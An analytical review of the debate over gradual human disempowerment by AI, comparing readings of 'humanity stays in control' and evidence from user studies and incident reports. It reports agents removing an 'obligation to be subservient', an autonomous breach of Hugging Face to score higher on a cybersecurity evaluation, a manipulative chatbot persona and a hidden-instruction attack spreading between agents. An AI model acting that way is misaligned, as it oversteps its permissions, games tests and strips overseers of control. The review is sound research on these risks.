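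The aristocracy lost power as a class, while its individual members kept their comforts. Barnett avoids the fallacy of division because he does not infer from the decline of the class that each aristocrat suffered. However, his argument is about welfare rather than control, so it establishes none of the four readings of "humanity stays in control". Barnett grants that humanity as a whole might lose control but denies that individuals need to suffer for it. His argument therefore doesn't help show that gradual disempowerment will not happen. Anyone who thinks it will happen has to explain why it would be bad, and the comfortable aristocrats make that harder. Duvenaud used the English aristocracy to argue for the opposite conclusion in the interview with Wiblin.

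Readers of Barnett's comment asked what people could offer in trade if machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people would have property, as retired people do, and the protection of the law. Any individual is already far weaker than everyone else combined. Others could together kill or rob that person with little effort, but most people do not live in fear of this because a legal system protects them. Laws could likewise protect people among AIs that were collectively much stronger.

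The comparison leaves out that the law works now because others could overpower any individual who helps to enforce it, so nearly everyone has a reason to keep it. AIs that no longer needed people might have no such reason to respect people's rights. One critic asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitats. The analogy is harsh, because people would write the first laws that AIs had to follow, and chimpanzees never had that chance. But it shows that Barnett must assume that laws protecting people would last after people had lost the power to make and enforce them. If people could still make and enforce such laws, humanity would keep an important part of its collective control.

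The same critic asked about returns on capital. If AIs managed capital better than people, they might come to own nearly all of it without breaking any law. People could hire AIs to invest for them, as in the strategy-stealing assumption. But that assumption would apply to AIs that work for people, not to the independent AIs with their own goals that Barnett had in mind. Aristocrats who kept their land owned something everyone else needed. It is uncertain whether people would own anything comparable in an economy of machines.

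### Would aligned AIs make agreements for their owners?

Several of these arguments would extend to the collective reading if aligned AIs reliably found and enforced the agreements their principals needed. Some participants in the debate gave reasons to think the AIs would do this.

Kosoy argued that an AI that did not know how to cooperate could design one that did. It would also have an incentive to become cooperative itself if it thought there was even a small chance that the others would. In the community of 100, this might work if each AI adopts the rule "abstain if all the other AIs verifiably have this same rule, and otherwise hand over". If all 100 adopt it, nobody hands over and everyone stays at 0. A member who drops the rule causes all the others to hand over and ends at −20, so nobody gains by dropping it, even without a government or a penalty. Adopting the rule is also safe,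 because an AI that has it hands over when the others don't cooperate.

The rule works only if the AIs can check one another's rules, and it fails completely if one member refuses to join. A rule that tolerated holdouts would be less fragile, but each member would then prefer to be a holdout, as with the binding agreement. Kosoy thought it plausible that AIs could solve cooperation once single-single alignment was solved, but also that researchers needed to understand these questions much better.

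Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that a few powerful governments could stop uncontrolled AI competition with less need for clever rules. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produced more than half of the world's output and had an even larger share of the AI and computing industries. Aligned AI advisers would tell these governments that uncontrolled competition was about to kill everyone, including their leaders. The same governments regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. They are few enough to bargain and powerful enough to impose the result on everyone else. Shulman noted that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

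If that is right, it supports the collective reading for one outcome, the survival of humanity, because nearly everyone wants to survive and leaders share the danger. The support is much weaker for outcomes in which leaders do not share the loss. In the community of 100, a ruling group of 33 or fewer who kept the gains would benefit from every handover, and honest advisers would tell them so. The governments in Shulman's argument might prevent extinction and still let most of their citizens lose all influence.

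The participants disagreed even about survival. Critch gave at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century, and about a 3 percent chance that a single system would take over the world. Shulman thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but probably would not. Neither derived these estimates from a model.

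Another participant asked whether the advisers would be competent, describing a scenario in which governments hand military decisions to AIs that sincerely try to serve them but are not very good at strategy. The AIs make automatic commitments to retaliate, believing them safe, and a war starts that moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman replied that AIs powerful enough for governments to trust them with nuclear weapons should be able to forecast that risk. The disagreement is about the AIs' skill, and intent alignment guarantees only their loyalty.

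A treaty enforced by an AI would avoid the danger that one side breaks its word. In the forecast *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs can jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, whose overriding instruction is to enforce their treaty, whatever orders it receives later. This would solve the enforcement problem in the example with 100 people. But if no later order can change what the enforcer does, people cannot undo the treaty if they find a mistake in it, so the arrangement fails the reversibility criterion. A treaty that people could amend would pass, but it would be easier to weaken.

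One commenter on the 2025 paper compared near-perfect alignment to everyone becoming smarter and thinking faster. People would get better at setting up agreements and also better at evading them, but the commenter thought it more likely than not that the first effect would outweigh the second. Duvenaud thought his own view depended on the same question of whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

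| Argument | What it establishes if its premises hold | What it would need to reach the collective reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Kosoy and Christiano:** terrible outcomes for owners show that their AIs were misaligned | A distributive claim: no owner suffers a disaster that the owner's AI could have prevented alone | AIs can also prevent the disasters that take joint action |
| **Christiano:** people can copy any strategy that unaligned AI uses | The pooled-share reading | People can agree on how to use their combined share |
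| **Greenblatt:** good advice and self-interest keep power in human hands | The some-humans reading | Those with power answer to everyone else and can keep agreements with one another |
| **Roger:** shareholders and rulers keep power over AIs | The some-humans and pooled-share readings, and the collective reading for disasters that voters recognize and one state can stop | Voters can also act on slow changes and on those that cross borders |
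| **Barnett:** a group can lose power without its members being worse off | None of the four readings, but a claim about each person's welfare | People keep the power to make and enforce the laws that protect them |
| **Shulman:** a few well-advised governments will stop a race to extinction | The collective reading for survival | Governments respond in the same way when the loss falls only on their citizens |

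## Arguments that humanity loses control, read closely

Most of the optimists' arguments show that some humans would keep power, or that humans together would still own most of the world's wealth. The pessimists' conclusion, that humanity loses control, is just as ambiguous. It may mean that people together no longer steer what happens, even if each of them directs an obedient AI. It may mean that most people lose their influence while a few rulers and owners keep theirs. The strongest reading is that everyone loses influence, including rulers and owners. An argument for a weaker claim can easily look like an argument for the strongest one, because the word "humans" can be used to state all three.

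### How Kulveit and colleagues define their terms

In a footnote to their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as "the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want (individually or collectively)". They apply this definition to particular AI systems and to whole social systems such as the economy. What people want individually can conflict with what they want collectively. In the community of 100 people with obedient AIs, a market that sells each member the handover they order gives them what they want individually but not collectively, since all 100 would prefer that nobody hand over. Under this definition, the market could count as aligned or misaligned.

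The argument depends on the collective standard. Kulveit and colleagues later write that social systems can drift away from human interests "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals", so they deny that obedient AIs are enough for collective control. They claim only that such drift can happen, and the example of the 100 people is enough to support that.

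Kulveit and colleagues define "disempowered" as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Nearly all individuals already lack influence over large outcomes, since hardly anyone can change the course of a national economy alone. The claim therefore describes a loss only if "influence outcomes" refers to what people can do together. "Command resources" fits individuals better, because each person either has an income or doesn't. The definition also seems to require both losses. A population that lived well on dividends but had no say in anything would still command resources, yet Kulveit and colleagues also call it disempowered, in the relative sense.

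### From workers and citizens to humanity

In the economic argument, most people have money to spend because they work. If AI does that work instead, households lose their main source of income. That harms people who live on wages, which is most people but not everyone. Kulveit and colleagues then conclude that human preferences would shape the economy much less. The loss of wages alone does not support this, because the owners of automated companies have preferences too. An economy that builds yachts for a thousand owners and little for anyone else still serves human preferences, though very few people's.

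Kulveit and colleagues are aware of the gap. They write that the existing debate often focuses on AI concentrating power in a small group of humans, and that power might also pass to the AI systems themselves, because AI labor may be too fast, large in scale and complex for people to oversee, and because some AI systems may in effect own themselves. The first reason is about oversight rather than ownership. Few shareholders today understand how their companies make decisions, but they still collect dividends and can sell their shares. The second reason would take control from owners as well. It depends on laws or customs that let AIs hold property, and the remedies they propose include limits on AI ownership.

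Another argument is that owning capital does not protect people during rapid growth, because the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs in the Industrial Revolution. But the entrepreneurs were also human, so the example shows that today's owners could lose their position to other people. Humanity could still be in control on the some-humans and pooled-share readings if that happened.

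A shrinking human share of the economy does not by itself imply hardship for individuals. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, all of which go to humans, and AI then makes it grow to 10,000 units, of which humans get 2 percent. Humans now receive 200 units, twice as much as before. They are worse off only if the things they need become more expensive. If AI companies' demand for land and energy makes food ten times as expensive, 200 units buy only as much food as 20 used to, a fifth of what people could afford at the start.

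Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and that companies might stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need. But higher land prices also enrich landowners, so some people would go hungry while others could sell their land at a high price. To conclude that everyone becomes destitute, one must also assume that human landowners lose their land or can no longer buy food with the proceeds from selling it. Without this assumption, the inference from humanity's poverty to each person's poverty is a fallacy of division.

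The worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not always involve poverty. They compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems that the animals neither understand nor influence. Such people would have lost all control without going hungry. They discuss this loss of control under absolute disempowerment, together with the inability to meet basic needs, but a population could suffer either without the other.

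In Kulveit and colleagues' discussion of culture, the group and its members fare differently from the outset. Many Indigenous artists in North America use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and reach more people, and ties between tribes have become stronger. Yet their cultures are now marginal within modern states. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human culture as a whole could likewise thrive but become marginal, with machines producing and consuming most culture. The example illustrates well how a people can suffer a loss while its members gain. As evidence about humanity, it has the same limit as the aristocracy example, because other humans gained the influence.

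Culture also makes a loss of collective control harder to detect. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want. If AI systems produced most of the culture, they could change people's wishes to fit the outcome, and a survey might find that everyone was content. So an outcome that matches people's wishes shows collective control only if those wishes influenced the outcome.

Their example of a cultural pattern that machines spread is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, these became training data for later models, and other companies' models could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Nobody planned this, but AI companies noticed it and usually adjusted their products to prevent it, so the episode is also a small example of people correcting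 a development they did not want.

The historical evidence is strongest for the state, and it supports a loss of control by most people. In states that live on oil revenue rather than taxes, citizens take less part in politics, and governments use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. The rulers of these states remain in control. Automated police and armies would have a similar effect, because a government would no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues list control as a reason for states to adopt AI, because AI systems that people successfully control, unlike human officials, do not build their own power bases or challenge authority. A ruler with this motive would use AI against citizens and rivals but would have good reason to avoid depending on it.

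Kulveit and colleagues extend the loss of control to rulers by suggesting that politicians may come to rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Even politicians might then have little connection to major decisions. Ministers already rely on experts for all of this, and they keep control as long as they can get a second opinion or replace the expert. The worry is justified if no human can check AI advice or do without it.

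One argument about the state directly supports the collective reading. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone a generous income. Each person is secure, but the state no longer depends on its citizens for revenue, while they depend on it for their living, so they have less influence over it than before. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the attempt to fix the economy leaves people relying even more on the state to serve them. A policy can therefore protect every individual's income and still reduce what people can do together.

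| Area | Loss that the argument supports best | What a loss by everyone would also require |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | Workers lose their income and bargaining power. | Owners can no longer direct their companies or spend the profits. |
| **Culture** | People together have less say in how culture develops. | No group of people can shape even its own culture. |
| **State** | Citizens lose influence over governments. | Rulers lose influence over governments too. |

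### Loyal representatives who cannot agree

Critics replied that people with loyal AI representatives would see these losses coming and prevent them. Duvenaud answered that even fully aligned personal representatives would not necessarily solve important collective action problems, though he was not certain. His example is a group of local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to make binding commitments, or refuse a complicated power-sharing deal because it might eventually leave their side powerless.

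Even skilled negotiators can fail to reach a deal when they compete to make commitments. Suppose two towns would save a total of 10 million dollars by disarming. Each diplomat tries to get the larger share by publicly committing to accept no less than 7 million. The demands total 14 million, so no deal is possible and both towns keep paying for weapons. Each diplomat served its town loyally, and the commitment might have worked if only one of them had made it. Better diplomats could avoid this by agreeing on a fair split before either makes a commitment, but greater skill could also just make them faster at committing.

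Duvenaud says the empirical crux is whether smarter parties would solve such problems more easily. Elsewhere he says that people may be fine if avoiding a race to the bottom takes little sacrifice, but may knowingly enter one if it takes a lot. Even when an agreement requires little sacrifice, though, each party may want to be the one who stays out, as in the community of 100, so people also need a way to get everyone to join.

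Duvenaud also compares humanity to monkeys in a valuable forest next to a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely look after their interests, but other people, companies and governments pursue their own growth. The representatives cannot always earn as much as people who work for themselves, so they become a small, weak constituency. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and they then go bankrupt paying rent.

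In this story all the monkeys lose, whatever they own. But some of the humans in the city work for no monkey, and they correspond to AIs that work for no person. If every human worked for some monkey, the buyers of the forest would also be acting for monkeys, and a few monkeys would end up owning the forest. The analogy therefore supports the claim that everyone loses only if independent AIs exist and can outcompete those that serve people. Duvenaud admits that the analogy is complicated and invites readers to point out where it fails.

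In his more concrete example, a government deploys an AI slightly more capable than humans. Some people want its guiding principles to put world peace first and others want them to put domestic interests first, so the AI receives a muddled mixture. It never manages to arrange global cooperation. Factions inside the government compete to rewrite its principles, and it ends up promoting the growth of a particular power structure, while "the rest of us are permanently marginalized". "The rest" implies that someone is not marginalized. If officials in that structure benefit and can still direct the AI, humans remain in control on the some-humans reading.

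Duvenaud accepted that the paper should perhaps have discussed power grabs by humans. He added that the slower things change, the harder it is to tell grabbing power from growing to survive, and asked whether founding a company or a political party counts as a power grab. This is a fair point about motives, but it leaves open who would be in control at the end, which determines whether most people or everyone would have lost control.

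Another reply questions whether even powerful people are in control now. One of the paper's authors wrote that institutions, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AIs, and that these institutions serve people much less than they seem to. Another comment defending the paper said that chief executives and prime ministers serve their organizations more than they direct them, receiving money and status in return for doing what keeps the company or state growing. If AIs become loyal to institutions in this sense, there may be no human in charge of them, even if they obey well.

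Leaders do work under such constraints. A chief executive who ignores profits is likely to lose the job. But human directors would choose another human as the replacement, and if all the directors and shareholders agreed to close the company, it would close. Greenblatt similarly objected that corruption and coordination failures waste resources and move power between people, but he saw no reason why they would move it away from people altogether. A defender of the paper answered that these problems already give power to bureaucracies and automated decision systems. The dispute would be easier to settle if both sides asked whether any group of people could still change what the institution does, and how large that group would have to be.

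The defense also included an exchange in which a person asks a wise AI for help, and the AI replies that avoiding disempowerment would take massive government reform. It adds that it can't advise on anything that might destabilize the government, because overseers loyal to the government are watching it. This AI is not aligned with the person who consults it, so the example gives a reason to doubt that people will get AIs with single-single alignment. It does not address whether such AIs would be enough to prevent disempowerment.

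### Giving up control one decision at a time

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds a premise that Kulveit and colleagues left unstated. AIs will increasingly act without the direct control of an owner, because this is more efficient, and anyone who insists on keeping control will lose to those who don't. Only active coordination could prevent this. The loss of control could happen without the AIs disobeying, misunderstanding their instructions or conspiring against people.

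Mowshowitz starts from a world that is as favorable as possible on the distributive reading. Everyone has a superintelligent AI that obeys only its user, although companies and governments have more powerful ones. People get the best results by giving an AI a goal and letting it gather resources and pursue the goal alone, so everyone has to do this to keep up. Mowshowitz concludes that "soon, the people aren't making those decisions anymore." This is a stronger conclusion than the example of the 100 people supports, because those people still direct their AIs when they end up with a result that nobody wants. In Mowshowitz's scenario individuals lose control too, so "humanity stays in control" becomes false even on the distributive reading.

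The argument has to show that people lose the ability to intervene, not just that they stop using it. An owner who leaves an AI alone for years but can recall it at any time still has some control, even if recalling it would be expensive. Competition explains why owners would rarely intervene, but it is less clear why they would give up the right to do so. One reason may be that others prefer to deal with an AI whose owner can't cancel its promises. If so, owners who kept the right would lose business, and the step from obedient AIs to everyone losing control would be more plausible.

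The economist Tyler Cowen objected to the 2025 paper by asking when humans were ever in control. Mowshowitz replied that no single entity has been, but that people's preferences and decisions have been the main influence on outcomes, though some people's have counted more than others'. He added that when systems failed people badly enough, people eventually changed or replaced them. He is claiming that outcomes have responded to people and that people could reverse bad ones, which answers Cowen without assuming that humanity has ever been a single agent.

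Cowen also argued that an individual already has almost no bargaining power against a coordinated society, but that societies hardly ever coordinate against one law-abiding person. He expected lasting checks and balances among AIs for similar reasons. Mowshowitz answered that the danger does not depend on collusion. Competing AIs may restrain each other without protecting people, just as checks and balances among humans do not keep monkeys alive. Cowen's point is a good reply to the fear of an AI conspiracy, but the argument by Kulveit and colleagues does not assume that AIs conspire.

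Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion about ordinary business uses of AI, that individually safe agents do not necessarily form a safe system. Their report for Australia's industry department, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, examines companies whose AI agents deal with other companies' agents. Its main point is that the available controls, and who can apply them, differ between three settings. One organization may govern all the agents, several organizations may share a set of rules, or agents may meet on the open internet, where no authority governs them all.

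In the open setting, each company may control its own agents while nobody controls all the agents together. If many companies' agents connect to the same public tool and an attacker hides instructions in its output, the agents can pass those instructions on to other companies within hours, and no single operator can stop the spread. Reid and colleagues describe this as a possible scenario, though researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on AI agents. They also describe how Let's Encrypt solved a shared problem by offering websites free, automated certificates that verify their identity. Nearly the whole web adopted them, but nobody has yet provided an equivalent for AI agents.

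These findings support the collective reading for particular outcomes, such as the security of shared tools. Reid and colleagues go further in a short passage outside the scope of their report. They argue that as AI agents replace human judgment step by step, each handover can look reasonable and remain well controlled, yet the cumulative effect is gradual human disempowerment. They expect agents to outcompete arrangements that include people because agents are faster and more efficient. They also expect markets to do little to prevent the resulting harms, because the harms are not economic.

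Two details limit what this passage establishes. "Well controlled" means that the organization that deploys the agents controls them, so agents could be well controlled even if most people directed no AI at all. Reid and colleagues name two harms, the loss of dignity in work and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, and both fall on individuals. These losses could be widespread even in a country whose parliament still decided how employers may use AI. The passage gives a plausible reason why many acceptable decisions could add up to an unacceptable result, but no evidence that they will.

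### Two teams in competition

A defender of the 2025 paper offered a toy model in reply to Greenblatt. Two teams, each made up of humans and AIs, compete for power, and both begin with their humans in charge. Team A's humans ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B's humans ask for the same, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. The defender predicted that team A would survive, but that its humans would no longer be in power.

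The reasoning is easy to state exactly. Let *X* be the set of strategies available to both teams, and let *P*(*x*) be the power that strategy *x* brings. If *C* is the set of strategies that keep the humans in charge, then

max *P*(*x*) over all *x* in *X* ≥ max *P*(*x*) over all *x* in both *X* and *C*.

Team B chooses from fewer strategies, so it can never do better than team A. It does worse whenever the strongest strategy involves removing the humans. The inequality does not show how much worse, but in the model even a tiny disadvantage eliminates team B, because only the stronger team survives.

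Team A's humans also, oddly, ask for power for their team, which gains it while they lose their own. A team can become more powerful as its human members become less so, and overlooking this is the fallacy of division. Greenblatt asked what would happen if the humans in B instead asked their AI to make *them* as powerful as possible.

Greenblatt's amended version has two AI companies. Company A only wants AIs descended from its own to have power. Company B wants its humans to control as many resources as possible. Governments and everyone else do nothing. To avoid assuming that the smallest disadvantage is fatal, Greenblatt sets the gap between the companies at random, with B equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead.

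If developers have solved alignment, B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does while leaving the final decisions about resources to B's humans. Keeping those humans alive takes a tiny fraction of the resources. B therefore wins almost half the time, as it would if it didn't care about human control.

If they have not solved alignment, B spends a month on the problem and has a 50 percent chance of success. B must start more than one month ahead to keep its lead after this delay, which covers two of the six months in the range. Its chance of winning the race and keeping control of its AI is therefore 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, down from about one half. Greenblatt regarded this as a failure to align AI rather than the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

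The two sides disagree most about whether keeping humans in charge requires a delay once or repeatedly. Greenblatt expected a one-time delay. In the amended model, a total delay of *d* months, up to three, leaves B with a (3 − *d*)/6 chance of staying ahead. A single one-month delay therefore leaves a 1/3 chance, but if three successive generations of AI each required a one-month delay, the chance would fall to zero, even if B aligned every one of them.

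Even without a rule that only the strongest survives, a repeated loss of relative power is fatal. Suppose keeping humans in charge reduces team B's power relative to team A's by 1 percent. If this happens once, B keeps 99 percent of its relative power from then on. If it happens every week, B has about 59 percent after a year and 35 percent after two.

The defender gave two reasons to expect caution to remain a competitive disadvantage. First, people need strong evidence before they can responsibly trust even an aligned AI, and such evidence is expensive, so those who skip the checks gain an advantage. Second, an aligned AI might truthfully tell its owner that it can build a successor that will win the competition but has only a 90 percent chance of being aligned, and the owner might tell it to go ahead. If this happened seven times and the risks were independent, the chance that every successor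 was aligned would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent, even though the original AI had obeyed its owner and given honest advice.

The defender had also argued that organizations could not wait hours or weeks for humans to meet and reach an informed decision when AIs could simulate the meeting in seconds. Greenblatt answered that people need not approve each decision, since an aligned AI can act at full speed on their behalf, and that what matters is who ultimately gets to spend the profits. Both sides therefore expect AIs to make nearly all the decisions, but they disagree about whether humans can keep final authority while giving up almost nothing.

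If company B wins, the people in B are in control, while everyone outside the two companies has played no part. So even the favorable result supports only the some-humans reading. But if human control is a lasting competitive disadvantage and no agreement limits the competition, the model explains how everyone could lose, including those who began with the most power. The arguments from oil states and lost wages give no reason to expect this.

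### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control leave out much of what societies do when technology threatens them. In two such scenarios, one of them by Kulveit and colleagues, each loss of influence makes the next more likely. Jedlička finds that they include no feedback that works the other way, show little of the collective action and conflict that have accompanied earlier technologies, and present people mainly as onlookers.

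Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in creative industries have gone on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička expects that people who depend on the AI industry for their living may form one political bloc, and people who have lost work or autonomy may form another. The workers whom AI displaces are often highly skilled and may be better at organizing than the loom breakers were. Resistance could also begin before AI can replace people, if enough of them expect to be replaced. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity, a break in social development caused by the expectation of a technological singularity.

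The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and revolution, and they devote a section to the hope that the economy, culture and the state will keep one another in check. They argue that companies and officials can also use the links between these systems to weaken people's influence, as tobacco companies did for decades when they used their wealth to shape policy and public attitudes. They also expect governments with AI-run security forces to predict and stop unrest. Jedlička notices this last argument but thinks it gets too little attention.

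The outcome may depend on when people resist, a question neither side settles. While companies still need workers and governments still need soldiers, people can strike and refuse orders as well as vote. If they notice the problem only after those needs disappear, they may have little to bargain with.

Jedlička also objects to the claim that disempowerment would be global. The United States, the European Union and China have different laws and institutions, so AI is likely to spread through them at different speeds and with different results. Even if one country's citizens lost all influence, others might keep theirs. Kulveit and colleagues' reply is that countries that give up some of the economic benefits of AI to protect people's influence may fall behind, so that the most powerful economies are those whose populations have the least power. This reply again assumes that human control brings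 a lasting disadvantage, this time for whole countries.

Conflict would not necessarily restore collective control either. If either AI's supporters or its opponents won, the winning side would decide the outcome, and a suppressed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, as Jedlička acknowledges. The paper offers historical comparisons, not estimates of how likely resistance is to succeed. It gives good reasons to doubt that a smooth slide into powerlessness is the only plausible future, but does not show that people would avoid powerlessness.

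A more direct objection applies only to the strongest claim, that everyone would face absolute disempowerment. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, everyone would then have an extremely large incentive to solve the problem. Because the losses come gradually, people would also understand them better by then and could use powerful AI to respond.

"The incentives of all humans" can mislead in the same way as "humans". All 100 members have an incentive to see the problem solved, but each has an incentive to hand over anyway. A large shared loss does not by itself give anyone a reason to act alone. The objection is stronger for the most powerful people. If a few rulers and owners were about to lose everything, they would be few enough to negotiate and would have the means to enforce an agreement. They have no such selfish reason to act if only other people lose.

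### What it would take to show that everyone loses

The claim that most people lose control is easier to defend than the claim that everyone does. Workers can lose their bargaining power while owners keep theirs, and citizens can lose influence to a government that officials still direct. Either loss would make the collective reading false, because outcomes would no longer depend on what people together want. A pessimist who claims only that most people lose control does not need to show that AIs escape every owner's control.

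Greenblatt conceded that everyone could in principle lose even with aligned AI. If all people sought power without coordinating, they could damage one another so much that each was left with almost nothing while something other than humans gained control. But Greenblatt saw no very plausible account of how this would happen and thought the 2025 paper did not provide one.

An argument that everyone loses control would have to explain why even the best-placed people could not protect themselves. Keeping humans in control would have to be a disadvantage with each new generation of AI, even for the richest companies and strongest states. Owners would also have to lose the practical ability to stop or redirect their AIs, so that neither a share certificate nor a presidential order had any effect. And the few people who still had power would have to fail to reach an agreement, although all of them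 stood to lose it.

Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's description of one way this could end. Companies automate one industry after another until these industries can sustain an economy that needs no humans. People then die out from pollution, resource depletion or war. Critch put the chance of human extinction by such a gradual route at 50 percent, most of it from a loss of control between 2030 and 2040. If humanity went extinct, it would have lost control on every reading. But the estimate is a personal judgment, and the scenario also requires an explanation of why no owner or government stops the process while it still can.

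Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much AIs spend without supervision. These figures would measure how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take it back. Better evidence would come from cases in which a company's owners, or a government with public support, tried to reverse an AI-run process. If they succeeded without much difficulty or loss, they had kept control despite delegating the work. If they repeatedly failed, even when they agreed among themselves and the law supported them, that would be evidence that rulers and owners were losing control along with everyone else.

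## Which evidence bears on which reading

Most of the evidence in this debate comes from experiments on individual users, reports of disobedient AI agents, income statistics, and news about pauses and laws. Each kind bears on a particular reading of "humanity stays in control", but people often use it to support a different one. Hardly any evidence comes from attempts to take back a process that AI runs.

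### Individual users

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested how people perform after losing access to an AI assistant. In the first experiment, paid participants in the United States worked through 15 fraction problems. One group could use an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5 for the first 12. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. It was then removed without warning, and both groups did the last three problems unaided. People who had used the AI solved 57 percent of these, against 74 percent for those who had never had it. They also skipped more problems, 20 percent against 11 percent, although wrong answers carried no penalty.

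Part of that gap is probably an artifact. Liu and colleagues dropped participants who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this filter by copying. Together with an attention check, the filter removed only 6 of 191 people from the AI group but 43 of 163 from the other. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were already bad at fractions. A second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, screened everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap shrank, with the AI group scoring 71 percent and the others 77, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76 percent and the others 89.

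How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61 percent of the AI group who reported mainly asking for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the choice may reflect motivation that would have affected their scores anyway.

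Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and the test followed immediately, so these trials don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with months of use. Even a lasting effect would be a loss of skill, whereas the distributive reading is about who directs the AI. Someone who can no longer add fractions can still tell an assistant to do the accounts, but the loss would weaken their control if they could no longer tell whether the accounts were right.

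Liu and colleagues present their results as cognitive evidence for the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. The results would support it only if losing skills also made people lose their place in the economy or the state. Kulveit and colleagues describe one way this could happen, called anticipatory disinvestment. Once companies and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to provide or seek training for it, and the resulting shortage of trained people speeds up the shift to AI. The trials did not test this, because no participant had to decide whether a skill was still worth learning.

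*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of who directs whom. Two of its co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the 2025 gradual disempowerment paper. The 2026 study analyzes 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude on its consumer site between 12 and 19 December 2025. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Suppose a resident is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into priorities she doesn't hold, or draft a public comment that misstates her view.

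To protect users' privacy, an AI model rated the conversations, and its ratings nearly always came within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale. Roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076 percent) had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. Signs that such a distortion had happened appeared in 0.048 percent, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Sharma and colleagues regard these as minimum figures, because people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 percent in software development.

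These figures mostly support the distributive reading for the people in the sample, but they count conversations rather than people. If each user had ten conversations that week and every severe case involved a different user, severe cases would affect 0.76 percent of users, ten times the headline figure. The data also leave out people who don't use AI, so the study cannot show that *each* person directs an AI.

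Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. This counts against the optimists' expectation that people with faithful advisers would ask hard questions and heed the answers. But advice about a breakup is very different from advice about the direction of an economy, and people who rate their conversations may differ from people who don't.

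Sharma and colleagues distinguish what they measure from whether the world suits a person's values. Someone may see the facts clearly, judge for herself and act accordingly, yet live in circumstances she would never have chosen. The 100 people with obedient AIs are in this position, and a researcher who rated their conversations could find no disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues do suggest a link to the larger process. They hypothesize that teams of people and AIs may outcompete people who work alone, and that if the teams' work drifts from the values of the people in them, much of the economy and culture will too. Their data cannot test this hypothesis.

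### Agents that disobey

OpenAI has published cases in which its own agents misbehaved. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under a new disclosure framework, including one about an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported cases involving financial, medical and government data. These brought the total to 19 by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the new cases critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

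These 19 cases count against the distributive reading at its most basic level, because a person does not direct an agent that ignores its instructions. They matter less for the collective reading, which could fail even if every agent obeyed. The rate of such cases is unknown without the number of tasks the agents carried out. It would be about one in 53,000 if they did a million tasks in that period, and one in 53 million if they did a billion. A count may also rise because a company has become better at noticing and reporting trouble.

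Collecting cases from many companies does not remove the problem. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database that leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, relies mostly on public reports, so its compilers cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept private or never caught. They grade each case by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop it, which is more informative about control than the number of incidents.

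How people responded also matters. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In this case people noticed a problem and intervened. A company that takes months to find a critical incident cannot intervene in the meantime, however obedient its agents usually are.

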